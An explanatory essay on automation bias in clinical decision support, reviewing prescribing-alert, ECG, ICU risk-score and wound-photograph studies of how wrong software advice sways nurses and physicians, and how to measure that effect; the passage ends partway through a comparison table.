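# Automation bias in clinical decision support: how wrong recommendations sway nurses and other clinicians, and how shadow-mode trials measure it

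## What a displayed recommendation can do to a clinician's judgement

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a score, an alert or a recommendation about a particular patient. Hospitals use it to warn of a dangerous drug combination as a doctor enters a prescription, to print a provisional reading on an electrocardiogram (ECG, the trace of the heart's electrical activity), or to flag a patient who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Suppose a triage nurse, who sorts arriving patients by how soon they need care, has assessed a patient and would have called him urgent, but the screen shows "low risk". If she sends him to the waiting room and he needed a doctor at once, the display has contributed to an error she would not have made alone. Deferring to the screen can also free a bed for someone sicker, if the patient was in fact low risk.

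Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Mosier and Skitka coined the term in 1996, and much of the early research concerned pilots and cockpit aids. The bias produces two kinds of error. Clinicians make a commission error when they follow a wrong recommendation, and an omission error when they miss a problem because the software did not flag it. Following an explicit "low risk" rating for a sick patient, as in the nurse's case, is a commission error because the rating is a recommendation, even though the software also failed to raise an alarm. It would be an omission error if the screen had shown no rating and the nurse had relaxed because no alarm appeared.

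Anchoring is easy to confuse with automation bias. It is the tendency of a value seen early to pull a later estimate towards it, whether or not the value came from a machine. A nurse who sees "14% risk" and then examines the patient thoroughly may still end up closer to 14% than she would have otherwise, because her estimate started from that number. A colleague's remark or her own first impression could also anchor her, and anchoring to her own impression would make her less likely to follow the software. In a 2012 doctoral thesis reviewing the field, Goddard cites an experiment by Berner and colleagues in which physicians stayed strongly anchored to the diagnoses they had made before consulting a diagnostic program.

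Complacency, the other related concept, is a failure to monitor the machine. Goddard describes it as occurring mainly when several tasks compete for attention and people attend to the manual ones instead of checking the automated one. Automation bias can occur even when a person gives a single task their full attention, if they actively favour the machine's answer. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are multitasking, and at the end of a shift. Both tendencies lead to the same commission and omission errors, so we cannot distinguish them by counting errors.

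### Four combinations of judgement and advice

Unaided judgement is what the clinician decides, or would have decided, without seeing the software's output. Suppose the decision is yes or no, such as whether a case is urgent, and a reference standard (an independent judgement or the patient's later course) determines which answer was right. The unaided judgement and the advice can each be right or wrong, so there are four possible combinations.

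| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgement right | They agree, and the right answer stands | They disagree; following the advice is a harmful switch |
| Unaided judgement wrong | They disagree; following the advice is a helpful switch | They agree, and the wrong answer stands |

A helpful switch is a change from a wrong unaided judgement to a right one after seeing the advice, and a harmful switch is the reverse. With only two answers available, advice gives the clinician a reason to switch only when the two disagree. (It may still do something when they agree. A nurse who has wrongly settled on "not urgent" might have looked in on the patient again an hour later, and a matching score on the screen makes that less likely.)

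If every quantity is a share of all cases, the accounting is short:

accuracy with advice = unaided accuracy + helpful switches − harmful switches

Goddard reports a study by Westbrook in which clinicians answered questions about clinical scenarios before and after searching an online evidence system. They were right 29% of the time before and 50% after, and in 7% of cases they abandoned a right answer for a wrong one. They must therefore have replaced a wrong answer with a right one in 28% of cases, since 29 + 28 − 7 = 50. The net improvement of 21 points doesn't show the 7% of cases in which the search made the answer worse. A tool does net harm when the harm from switches to wrong answers exceeds the benefit from switches to right ones.

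Clinicians who agree with wrong advice might have made the same error without it, so counting how often they agree does not measure automation bias. That count mixes the two cells on the right of the table. Suppose the software wrongly labels 100 sick patients "low risk" and the nurse agrees about 60 of them. If she would have judged 45 of those 100 low risk by herself, at most a net 15 of her errors are due to the software's advice. She and the software may have misjudged the same patients for the same reason, perhaps because the patients' symptoms were faint.

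Researchers therefore also need the clinician's unaided judgement. They can ask each clinician for a judgement before and after showing the advice. Goddard calls a harmful change between the two a "negative consultation" and considers it the clearest measure of automation bias, but she adds that the studies reporting it did so mostly in passing and without a control group. A control group matters because clinicians can change their minds on a second look even without software. Researchers can also compare clinicians who see the advice with clinicians who do not. On live patients, they can use shadow mode for this comparison, in which the software runs and logs its output without showing it to the people giving care.

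### Prescribing with right, wrong and absent alerts

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, used a comparison of this kind to measure both sorts of error at once. They recruited 120 students in the last two years of medical degrees at Australian universities and had each work through nine scenarios on a simulated prescribing system. Each scenario gave a short patient history and a list of medicines to prescribe, one of which was plainly dangerous for that patient. A clinical pharmacist rated one of the nine planted errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

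Each student did three scenarios with no alerts and knew that the checking was off. In three others the software flagged the dangerous medicine and nothing else. In the remaining three it was wrong twice over: it let the dangerous medicine through and raised a false alarm about a safe one. The researchers allocated scenarios to these conditions at random. They also told students that the alerts were highly accurate but had occasionally been wrong, and that they should always double-check against a drug reference, which the system kept within easy reach. (In fact the software was wrong in half of the scenarios where it ran.)

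| Error | No alerts | Right alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission: prescribed the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Commission: withheld a safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The benefit of right alerts is large. They cut missed dangers by 40.8 percentage points. When the software stayed silent about the danger, students missed it 28.7 points more often than they did with no software at all, and when it raised a false alarm they withheld the safe medicine 56.9 points more often. (The paper gives these differences as "% more" and "% fewer", but they are percentage points.)

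Nearly eight in ten students missed the danger when the software was silent, but almost half missed it when working alone, so the first figure greatly overstates automation bias. Students caught 50.9% of the planted errors alone and 22.2% with silent software, which means the silence led them to miss a bit more than half of the errors they would otherwise have caught. The 64.3% figure for false alarms overstates the bias only slightly, because students working alone rarely withheld the safe medicine. Without the control scenarios, nobody could tell which of the two figures was closer to the software's actual effect.

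Lyell and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the scenarios. Low-complexity scenarios contained six pieces of information and three medicines, high-complexity ones contained seventeen and eight, and a third set interrupted the student with a dose calculation. Neither the complexity nor the interruption changed the rate of automation bias. This is weak evidence that complexity is harmless because, as the researchers acknowledge, the high-complexity scenarios were not much harder. Without alerts, students missed 48.3% of the dangers in them, against 45.8% in the low-complexity ones. The researchers also suggest that half-finished orders left visible on the screen may have helped students resume after the interruption.

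The interruptions offer a clue to why students made these errors, because they occurred only while a student was viewing drug information. In the wrong-alert condition, 116 of the 120 students triggered one, so nearly everyone had opened the drug reference at least once. Despite an instruction to check, 79.3% of those 116 still prescribed the dangerous medicine and 59.5% still withheld the safe one. Some may have looked up the wrong drug. Others may have read the right entry without taking it in, which earlier laboratory studies describe as looking but not seeing.

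The participants were students with little prescribing experience, and their mistakes on invented patients harmed nobody, so Lyell and colleagues decline to infer a rate for real wards. Because no student saw the same scenario with and without alerts, the study measures error rates but can't show whether an alert changed an individual student's decision. The students also overrode some correct alerts and prescribed the dangerous medicine in 8.3% of scenarios, sometimes because the patient usually took it.

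### Evidence from qualified staff

*Automation bias*, a systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), started from 13,821 papers and kept 74, most of them from healthcare and aviation. Goddard's thesis, which gives more detail, reports that most of the studies found that decision support improved performance overall. To estimate the effect of wrong advice, she pooled the results of four healthcare studies and found that it raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (risk ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44).

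That 26% comes from four studies, not 74. Three of them asked physicians to read ECGs with or without an erroneous computer interpretation. The fourth compared how well nurses spotted medication errors in computer-generated and handwritten orders. It is a looser fit, since an order is not quite advice, and it carries about an eighth of the weight. Across the four studies, participants made 231 errors in 427 decisions (54%) with the wrong output in front of them and 172 in 407 (42%) without it. The comparison therefore supports attributing about 12 errors per 100 decisions to the software, whereas counting how often participants agreed with the wrong output would have attributed all 54 to it.

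Twelve in a hundred can still matter a great deal, depending on the decisions. In one of the ECG studies, by Southern, 17 of the 56 residents who saw an erroneous interpretation recommended urgent revascularisation (a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart), compared with 5 of the 49 who did not see it.

Four further studies recorded participants' answers before and after advice. Harmful switches, from a right answer to a wrong one, made up 6% to 11% of cases. In Friedman's study, which used written cases, participants switched to the right diagnosis in 12% of cases and away from it in 6%.

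Goddard and colleagues attribute stronger bias to trust in the system, low self-confidence, inexperience with the task, heavy workload, complex tasks and time pressure. The thesis shows that the evidence for these factors is uneven. Dreiseitl and Binder found that physicians judging skin lesions changed their diagnosis in 24% of the cases where the software disagreed, and did so less when they were confident, which fits the list. But one study found that harder trials improved performance, apparently because participants inspected the data more closely. Practice at the task tends to protect people from the bias, whereas familiarity with the tool can make them monitor it less closely. Users also have little reason to keep checking a system that is nearly always right.

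The review lists several remedies: training users, making them accountable for their decisions, changing where the advice appears on the screen, showing up-to-date confidence levels beside it, and giving information instead of a recommendation. But six years later, Lyell and colleagues judged that interventions against automation bias, including training and prompts to verify, had had little success.

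### What reviews from 2026 add

Research has since grown much larger and moved from rule-based alerts to software that learns from data, but it still rarely takes place in clinical practice. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians. Only three recruited nurses, and only two took place in real clinical settings. The rest were surveys or laboratory simulations, and in twelve studies the "AI" was a researcher-controlled script.

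The measurement problem also remains. Of the 18 studies that tracked what clinicians did, eight counted agreement with the software and seven counted changes of decision. Two counted agreement with wrong advice and called it overreliance or automation bias, a measure that leaves out the clinicians' unaided judgement.

Five studies found that experts followed the software less than non-experts did, and five found no clear relationship. Two studies found that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice specifically. Developers often add explanations so that clinicians can spot a bad recommendation. These explanations improved performance in five of thirteen studies, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In three studies they made wrong advice more persuasive. Jackson and colleagues conclude that researchers should aim for "appropriate trust", where clinicians accept a recommendation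 only when it deserves acceptance, and stop treating more trust or acceptance as the goal.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, is more cautious about the evidence. He finds randomised evidence that AI helps clinicians in narrow detection tasks such as breast screening. He grades the evidence that wrong suggestions worsen their performance as a "signal", his term for results that rest on a single study or on designs open to other explanations, including simulated reading tests. That grade seems right for the size of the effect in practice. It is less persuasive as a reason to doubt that the effect exists, because Lyell's students and the physicians in the ECG studies erred in the same direction under controlled comparison. Sánchez also warns that trials seldom have the statistical power to detect harm, so thin evidence of harm should not be taken as evidence of safety.

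He also cites an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. It impaired their accuracy to a similar extent in both cases, so much of automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice under uncertainty. This makes little difference to a hospital deciding whether to switch on a display, because a wrong score misleads the nurse whatever the psychology behind it, and the software can repeat its mistake on every similar patient.

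### Complying without being persuaded

In 2023 Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, told the *Wall Street Journal* about an alert that had flagged one of her patients for sepsis. According to Becker's Hospital Review's account of the interview, she was sure the alert was wrong and that the algorithm was not accounting for his leukaemia. As she understood hospital rules, nurses had to follow the protocol once a patient was flagged. She would have needed a physician's approval to override the alert, and she said she could have been disciplined if she turned out to be wrong. She drew the blood, although doing so could expose the patient to infection and add to his costs, and the test came back negative.

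The hospital disputed her account of the rules, telling the newspaper that such protocols are recommended but not required. It said that nurses who strongly disagree should use their clinical judgement and contact the physician, and that they face no discipline for overriding an algorithm unless the act is "blatantly against standards of care".

Beebe did not show automation bias, even if the alert was plainly wrong. She had weighed the patient's condition, reached her own conclusion and kept it, so the alert did not replace her judgement. There was no harmful switch either, because the alert changed only what she did. From the outside, her case looks like a commission error, because she followed an alert and there was no sepsis. A researcher who saw only the blood order would have put her in the same category as a nurse who believed the screen. The negative test does not by itself prove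 that testing was a mistake, since an alert meant to catch sepsis early will prompt many tests that find nothing, and some of those will have been worth doing.

The two cases call for different remedies. Training Beebe to check alerts would not have helped, because she had already checked this one. A rule on overrides that nurses and managers understood in the same way might have helped. In the laboratory experiments by Skitka and colleagues that Goddard cites, people made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But Beebe believed she would have to answer for departing from the alert, which is a reason to follow it even when it looks wrong.

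It is unclear how common her situation is. National Nurses United, a nurses' union, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses, and 24% said that AI had prompted them towards care or staffing choices they believed were not in their patients' best interest. Of those, 17% said they were allowed to override it, 31% said they were not, and 34% said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor. These figures rely on nurses' own reports of what they believed and how they understood the rules, and at UC Davis the nurse and the hospital disagreed about the rules. To tell whether a clinician was persuaded by a recommendation or compelled to follow it, a study has to record what she thought as well as what she did.

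Compelled compliance could gradually become automation bias, however, if nurses who cannot act on their own assessments stop making them. Clinicians warned the *Journal* that colleagues who are penalised for overriding an algorithm will begin to rely on it more heavily.

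## Nurses rating intensive-care patients with an AI risk score

Lyell's students saw alerts that were either right or wrong. Many hospital tools instead show a percentage, which can be slightly or very inaccurate and may change how worried a nurse is before she makes a decision. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, systems engineers at Ohio State University, tested this kind of advice in a larger experiment. They published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025 and described it for general readers in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025).

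They recruited 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten historical cases from intensive care and rated their concern for each patient on a scale up to 10. (The scale started at 1 according to the researchers' article, and at 0 according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025).) The task imitated remote monitoring, so participants never met a patient. They worked from a display of demographic details, vital signs and laboratory results, to which the software added different things in different conditions:

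- nothing, so that participants had only the patient's data
- a predicted percentage, shown as a solid red bar, for how likely the patient was to need emergency attention
- annotations highlighting the data most relevant to the patient's condition
- both the prediction and the annotations

Compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when the AI's prediction was most correct and 96% to 120% worse when it was most misleading. Adding annotations to the prediction did not significantly change either result. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect.

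These figures are for the best and worst predictions, and most predictions from a real tool would fall between them. For a patient who stayed stable, for example, a prediction of 90% is more misleading than one of 55%.

### How performance can fall by more than 100%

An accuracy rate cannot fall by more than 100%, because nobody can get fewer than zero cases right. Morey and colleagues measured something else, namely how well participants' concern separated the emergencies from the other patients. In simplified form:

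performance = average concern for emergencies − average concern for non-emergencies

Suppose that without AI, the participants rate emergencies 7 on average and non-emergencies 3, a gap of 4 points. These ratings are invented, but the percentages applied to them are the reported ones.

| | Emergencies | Non-emergencies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 7.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 67% better | 8.3 | 1.7 | 6.7 |
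| 96% worse | 5.1 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| 120% worse | 4.6 | 5.4 | −0.8 |

A fall of 100% would eliminate the gap, and the ratings would no longer help identify who was in danger. A fall of 96% nearly eliminates it. At 120% the ranking is reversed, and participants worry more, on average, about the stable patients. A nurse who visited her patients in order of concern would then tend to reach the emergencies last.

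Wrong predictions can do much more damage than right ones do good, as they did here, even if people give the software the same modest weight every time. Suppose a nurse's rating is 65% her own view and 35% the software's, and her own gap is still 4 points. A perfect set of predictions, with every emergency at 10 and everyone else at 0, has a gap of 10. Her combined gap is then 0.65 × 4 + 0.35 × 10 = 6.1, an improvement of about 53%. If the predictions are exactly backwards, her gap is 0.65 × 4 − 0.35 × 10 = −0.9, a fall of about 123%. The negative gap means her ranking is reversed, even though she gives her own view almost twice as much weight as the software's. The loss is larger than the gain because the backwards predictions' gap is 14 points from her own, while the perfect predictions' gap is 6 points away. Both changes are close to the reported results, although the inputs are invented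 and other combinations would fit too.

### Why the strengths did not combine

Assessed separately, the participants and the algorithm did well on different patients, and neither was better across all ten cases. The algorithm did badly on some cases that participants without AI found easy. This looks like a promising basis for complementarity. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) defines complementarity as people and AI together outperforming either alone. If the nurse and the algorithm make up for each other's weaknesses, the pair ought to do well on every case.

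That only works if the nurse can tell which patients are which. When an easy case came with a misleading prediction, participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa, so they lost their advantage on the cases where the algorithm needed correcting.

Other research suggests this difficulty is common. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from many fields, in nearly all of which a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI, whichever was better alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 healthcare studies, which found a similar pattern. AI generally helped clinicians, but clinicians with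 AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected.

Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are better than the algorithm at a task are also better at knowing when to ignore it. They cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which people used the same interface and a 73%-accurate AI on different tasks. On bird photographs, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, so they would have done better by always agreeing with it.

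The Ohio State result doesn't quite fit this idea, because the participants were better than the algorithm on the easy cases and followed it anyway. Being better overall may give people the confidence to disagree, while being better on a few patients may not help much unless they know which ones.

### Failing to recognise a wrong prediction

Morey and colleagues write in AI Frontiers that the AI assistance appeared to change how participants thought about the patient. Their follow-on analyses suggest that participants did not reliably recognise when predictions were right or wrong. They reject laziness as an explanation for the errors and do not think participants were consciously leaving the decision to the AI.

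If that is right, the errors have less to do with complacency than with automation bias in people who are paying attention. Anchoring may also have contributed, since a bar showing 80% gave nurses a starting value that translates almost directly into a rating of 8 out of 10.

It is hard to be sure whether a student copied the bar or studied the vital signs and talked herself into agreeing with it, since she would have written 8 either way. A student who copied it might do better with a reminder to check, or with some accountability for the result, but one who has already checked needs a way to notice that the prediction does not fit the patient's data.

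Nurses saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results in every condition. In the combined condition they also saw annotations, but according to Ohio State University, performance collapsed even when this explanatory information did not support the prediction. The annotations gave almost no protection against wrong predictions. Rayo said that whatever effect they had was "roundly overwhelmed by the presence of that indicator".

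The finding also matters for regulation, because a rule that relies on a nurse to catch the software's mistakes works only if she can recognise them while looking at its output. The researchers note that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act and the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, both call for human oversight but do not address how AI shapes the overseer's decisions.

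Part of the trouble may lie in how forcefully the software presented its view. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, rank displays by "assertiveness". Neutral display of data is near the bottom, highlighting comes next, then recommending, then interrupting the user, and at the top the machine takes over. They advise designers to use the least assertive form that will do the job, because a misleading interjection does more damage when it is more assertive. The experiment's conditions line up roughly with the lower part of this scale, with annotations as highlighting and the percentage as a recommendation. (The fit is imperfect, because they also class any software that makes an inference as at least moderately assertive, which would include an AI that chooses what to highlight.)

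A hospital could follow this advice by removing the red bar and keeping the annotations. It should expect less harm from bad predictions but also less benefit from good ones, since annotations alone had a weaker effect in both directions.

Jalaeian and colleagues also want displays to show users how the software's output fails to match the real situation, even when the software can't detect the mismatch itself. They suggest showing the output next to related information that might reveal the mismatch. This seems sensible, although participants in the combined condition saw something similar and still followed the prediction. So far, the evidence for these design rules is a literature review and two rounds of feedback from a total of 21 practitioners, and Jalaeian and colleagues say the rules still need empirical evaluation.

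### Joint Activity Testing and the case against averages

The experiment also demonstrated Joint Activity Testing, a method the Ohio State laboratory has developed since 2020. Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, describe it as measuring how people and machines perform together as the challenge increases. A tester chooses cases on which the software does well, moderately and badly, and has people judge them with and without its help. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* describes the resulting "joint performance graphs", which plot performance against difficulty. In the nursing study, difficulty meant how misleading the prediction was.

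The graph is meant to expose brittleness, which Woods describes in *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy* as a sudden collapse in performance when events challenge a system's boundaries. Two displays might help nurses equally on typical patients, yet as the predictions worsen, the nurses' judgement might decline gradually with one display and sharply with the other. Testing the software alone could not distinguish the displays, because the difference lies in how nurses react.

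The researchers derive two minimum requirements from this for using AI in safety-critical settings: people and AI must be tested together, and the tests must cover the full range from strong to weak AI performance (Ohio State University, *Data Science Spotlight*, 2025). *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, for instance, supports the first requirement, arguing that the relevant question is whether physicians with AI outperform physicians without it, and under what conditions.

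The second requirement is the more distinctive one, and it rests on an argument against average scores. The midpoints of the reported ranges are a 60% improvement at best and a 108% decline at worst. If a tool's predictions were at their best for nine patients in ten and at their worst for the tenth, and the unaided gap were the same for both groups, the average change would be 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 108, or an improvement of about 43%. A hospital that saw only this average would correctly conclude that the tool helps its nurses a great deal, but would not learn that it reverses their judgement for one patient in ten.

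Much of the published evidence has this weakness. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review of 140 studies from 2015 to 2025, found that most of the studies reported benefits from working with AI, but that they usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes. Positive averages in such studies, and the positive average in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, are compatible with the Ohio State result.

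Someone deciding whether to switch on a tool still needs some kind of average, because she has to weigh the nine patients who gain against the one who loses. Joint Activity Testing can show her how badly things go when the software fails. To judge whether the benefit outweighs the harm, she also has to find out how often it fails on her own wards and how serious the consequences are.

Morey and colleagues acknowledge that the method also takes planning and expertise, and that it is slower and more expensive than automated tests of an algorithm. Most of the laboratory's earlier studies had only 20 to 30 participants. No test can cover every situation. The laboratory hopes to extrapolate from tested cases to untested ones, but a trend can fail to predict a sudden collapse. The researchers partly concede this when they warn against simply patching each failure that a test reveals, and recommend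 helping professionals to recognise and recover from failures that nobody anticipated.

An outside review, *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), judged the group's work promising but "not yet definitive". The later nursing study adds a much larger sample, but it comes from the people who developed and recommend the method, so an independent replication would be valuable.

### Would the effect be as large on a real ward?

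Nearly all the participants were students, mostly undergraduates. Participants enrolled through a course activity, which helps explain how the researchers found so many. The American Nurses Foundation funded the research through its Reimagining Nursing Initiative. The initiative had given Ohio State University $1.5 million for a project on AI and other technology in nursing education, according to the university's *American Nurses Foundation chooses 10 bold ideas to transform health care* (2022).

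If using students biases the result, it probably exaggerates the effect. Goddard and colleagues list inexperience among the causes of automation bias, and HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, on research published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, describes clinicians as "more resistant to incorrect AI guidance". The measure could add to the exaggeration because it expresses the shift as a percentage of the starting gap. If a misleading prediction shifts the gap by 4.8 points, the fall is 120% for a student who starts with a gap of 4 but 80% for an experienced nurse who starts with a gap of 6. Only the student's ranking reverses, even though both shifted by the same amount.

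The analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience, and Morey and colleagues say that years of experience do not reliably predict who recovers from an AI's mistakes. The type of participant also made no significant difference in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. But the study included only twelve licensed nurses, too few to show whether nurses on the wards would have resisted the bad predictions.

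The simulated setting could exaggerate or understate the effect. Participants lacked information that a bedside nurse would have. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* notes that nurses often pick up subtle signs of deterioration, such as a change in pallor or small changes in mental status. A nurse who sees that a "low risk" patient has turned grey and confused has a strong reason to doubt the score. The absence of such signs would exaggerate the effect for bedside care, though less so for real remote monitoring, where the nurse also works from a screen. Participants also did not have a ward full of alarms to deal with while they considered each case. Goddard and colleagues associate heavy workload and time pressure with stronger bias, so the experiment may understate the bias that nurses show on a busy ward.

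Participants' mistakes in the experiment could not harm anyone. People responsible for a real patient may check more carefully, in which case the experiment exaggerates the effect. But real consequences can also discourage disagreement, as they did for Melissa Beebe when she believed she could be disciplined for overriding an alert. The experiment also measured participants' concern rather than their actions. A nurse whose concern drops from 8 to 6 may still check on the patient, so some of the harm to the ratings might not affect care.

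The researchers deliberately included cases with bad predictions. This is a sound way to measure the effect of a bad prediction, and it doesn't by itself inflate the result. But the experiment doesn't show that an AI risk score makes nurses worse overall, because real tools may err far less often than the predictions chosen for the study. The high share of bad predictions may even have weakened the reaction to each one. Participants who noticed several implausible percentages among ten could have grown suspicious of the rest, which is less likely with a tool that is nearly always right.

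The experiment used only ten patient cases, which is a serious limitation. Rayo said that having 462 participants gave the team high confidence in its findings, and their roughly 4,600 ratings are plenty for estimating how this group responds to these cases. But the "most misleading" predictions can have concerned only a few patients. If one of those patients had unusually ambiguous vital signs, the fall would be larger than a typical bad prediction causes, and if one was so obviously ill that participants partly resisted the score, it would be smaller. Resolving this would require repeating the experiment with many more patients, including several for each degree of error in the prediction, rather than recruiting more students.

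## Nurses and physicians judging wound photographs

A German research group tested nurses and physicians, whereas the Ohio State team had tested mostly students. The group asked them the simpler question of whether a photograph of a chronic wound showed maceration, the softening and swelling of skin that has stayed wet for too long. In *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026) had 223 participants judge photographs without help and then judge photographs that came with a recommendation. The recommendations were based on a convolutional neural network, a program that learns to classify images, and some were wrong. Each participant made six decisions with a recommendation, for a total of 1,338.

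Whether the advice was correct affected decisions more than any characteristic of the clinician, with an odds ratio of 10.0 for a correct decision. The odds ratios were 2.44 for high unaided performance in the first phase, 1.89 for longer work experience, 1.55 for being a woman and 1.40 for a relevant formal qualification (only just significant, at p = 0.049). Profession, age, healthcare sector and stated trust in AI had no significant effect. Overall, adding the AI had an equivocal effect compared with the unaided baseline.

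### What an odds ratio of 10 means

The abstract describes participants as "ten times more likely" to decide correctly when the advice was right, but the figure is an odds ratio, which compares odds, not probabilities. Probability is the number of right decisions divided by all decisions, while odds are the number of right decisions divided by the number of wrong ones. If clinicians are right 40% of the time when the advice is wrong, their odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Ten times those odds is 6.67, which is a probability of 6.67 ÷ 7.67, or about 87%, so their accuracy slightly more than doubles when the advice is right.

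The same ratio corresponds to very different changes in accuracy, depending on the starting point:

| Accuracy with wrong advice | Accuracy with right advice | How many times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 9.2 |
| 10% | 53% | 5.3 |
| 40% | 87% | 2.2 |
| 60% | 94% | 1.6 |

An odds ratio means roughly "times as likely" only when the outcome is rare. Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues (2011), in *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios*, warn that reading it this way can substantially exaggerate an effect once the outcome occurs in more than 10% of cases, and correct answers to a yes-or-no question are nearly always more common than that. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, makes this mistake when it cites the wound study as showing that correct AI support raised the probability of an accurate decision "by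 a factor of ten".

The figure needs a second adjustment because it comes from a mixed model, which allows for some participants being better than others. *Hospital-level associations with 30-day patient mortality after cardiac surgery*, a statistical tutorial, explains that a ratio from such a model compares patients within the same hospital. In the wound study, the ratio compares decisions by the same clinician. The effect averaged over a whole staff is generally smaller, as *Use of a health information exchange system in the emergency care of children* notes about its own mixed models. The percentages in the table are therefore best read as applying to one clinician.

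The smaller ratios are easier to judge on the same scale. For a clinician who starts with a 60% chance of being right, a relevant qualification would raise it to about 68%, high baseline performance to 79%, and a change from wrong to right advice to 94%. The model multiplies the ratios for a clinician with several advantages, and 2.44 × 1.89 × 1.55 × 1.40 comes to 10.0. So an experienced, qualified woman with high baseline performance who gets wrong advice would be only about as likely to decide correctly as a man with none of those advantages who gets right advice. (This assumes that each ratio compares having the trait with lacking it, and that wrong advice sways everyone equally.)

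### The comparison with unaided judgement

All 1,338 decisions came from the aided phase, so the ratio of 10.0 compares right advice with wrong advice, without comparing either to having no advice. The abstract's statement that accuracy fell "reciprocally" when the advice was wrong is the same ratio inverted. The ratio can't show how much of the gap comes from right advice helping and how much from wrong advice harming. If clinicians were right 80% of the time alone, a ratio of 10 could mean that right advice raised accuracy to 98% and wrong advice did nothing, or that right advice did nothing and wrong advice cut accuracy to 29%.

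Comparing these results with the unaided phase helps to choose between these possibilities. Either extreme would have clearly raised or lowered average accuracy, but Kücking and colleagues found no clear shift, because gains from right advice and losses from wrong advice offset each other. Both effects could still be large. For illustration, if unaided accuracy were 80% and half the advice were right, accuracy of about 95% with right advice and 65% with wrong advice would fit both the odds ratio and an unchanged average.

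The average also depends on how often the researchers supplied wrong advice. In the group's earlier test of the same task, half of the recommendations were wrong, which makes yes-or-no advice no more informative than a coin toss. The classifier itself can be much more accurate, however. Kücking, Hübner and Busch (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, gave a classifier and 481 clinicians the same 30 photographs, all clear cases on which the experts agreed unanimously. The classifier got 90% right and the clinicians, working alone, averaged 79.3%, though both would probably do worse on ordinary photographs. The equivocal result therefore doesn't predict what would happen if a hospital installed the classifier.

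Everyone did the unaided phase first, so the AI's advice could not influence their unaided judgements. But participants may have improved with practice. If practice alone would have raised accuracy from 80% to 84%, an unchanged 80% in the aided phase would hide a loss of four percentage points due to the AI. Fatigue would have the opposite effect, making the AI look worse than it was. Both effects were probably small if the procedure matched that of the earlier test, which had six photographs per phase and no reported feedback on the answers.

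Differences between the photographs could matter more, because with six in each phase, one unusually hard photograph could noticeably change the average. The researchers could have dealt with this by randomly assigning each photograph to be aided for some participants and unaided for others, much as Lyell and colleagues did with their prescribing scenarios. They could also have measured the practice effect directly by having another group do both phases without AI.

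Practice effects should have little effect on the odds ratio of 10.0 because clinicians received both right and wrong advice in the aided phase. Differences between photographs could affect it more. If the wrong recommendations were the classifier's genuine mistakes, they may have concerned wounds that people also find hard to judge. Clinicians would then have done worse on those photographs even without advice, and the ratio would overstate the software's influence.

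Which advice counts as wrong is also somewhat uncertain. Maceration is hard to verify with an objective test, so the reference standard is expert judgement. In the 2025 study, agreement among the 481 clinicians was only "fair" (a kappa of 0.39, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), even though the photographs were clear cases. Some clinicians who followed "wrong" advice on a less obvious wound may have made a defensible judgement.

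### Measuring agreement with wrong advice

The earlier test took place between November 2023 and January 2024. In *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, Kücking, Hübner and colleagues analysed data from 210 participants (133 nurses and 77 physicians). They told participants that they would see recommendations but not that any could be wrong, whereas Lyell's students had been warned. They measured automation bias as the rate of agreement with the wrong recommendations, counting "not sure" as half an agreement, and found an average of about 39%.

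The two analyses tested similar characteristics against different outcomes:

| Characteristic | Agreement with wrong advice (2024) | Odds ratio for a correct decision, whether advice was right or wrong (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Better unaided performance | 24.7 points lower for a perfect score than for zero | 2.44 |
| Wound care training or qualification | 12.5 points lower | 1.40 |
| Women compared with men | 7.9 points lower | 1.55 |
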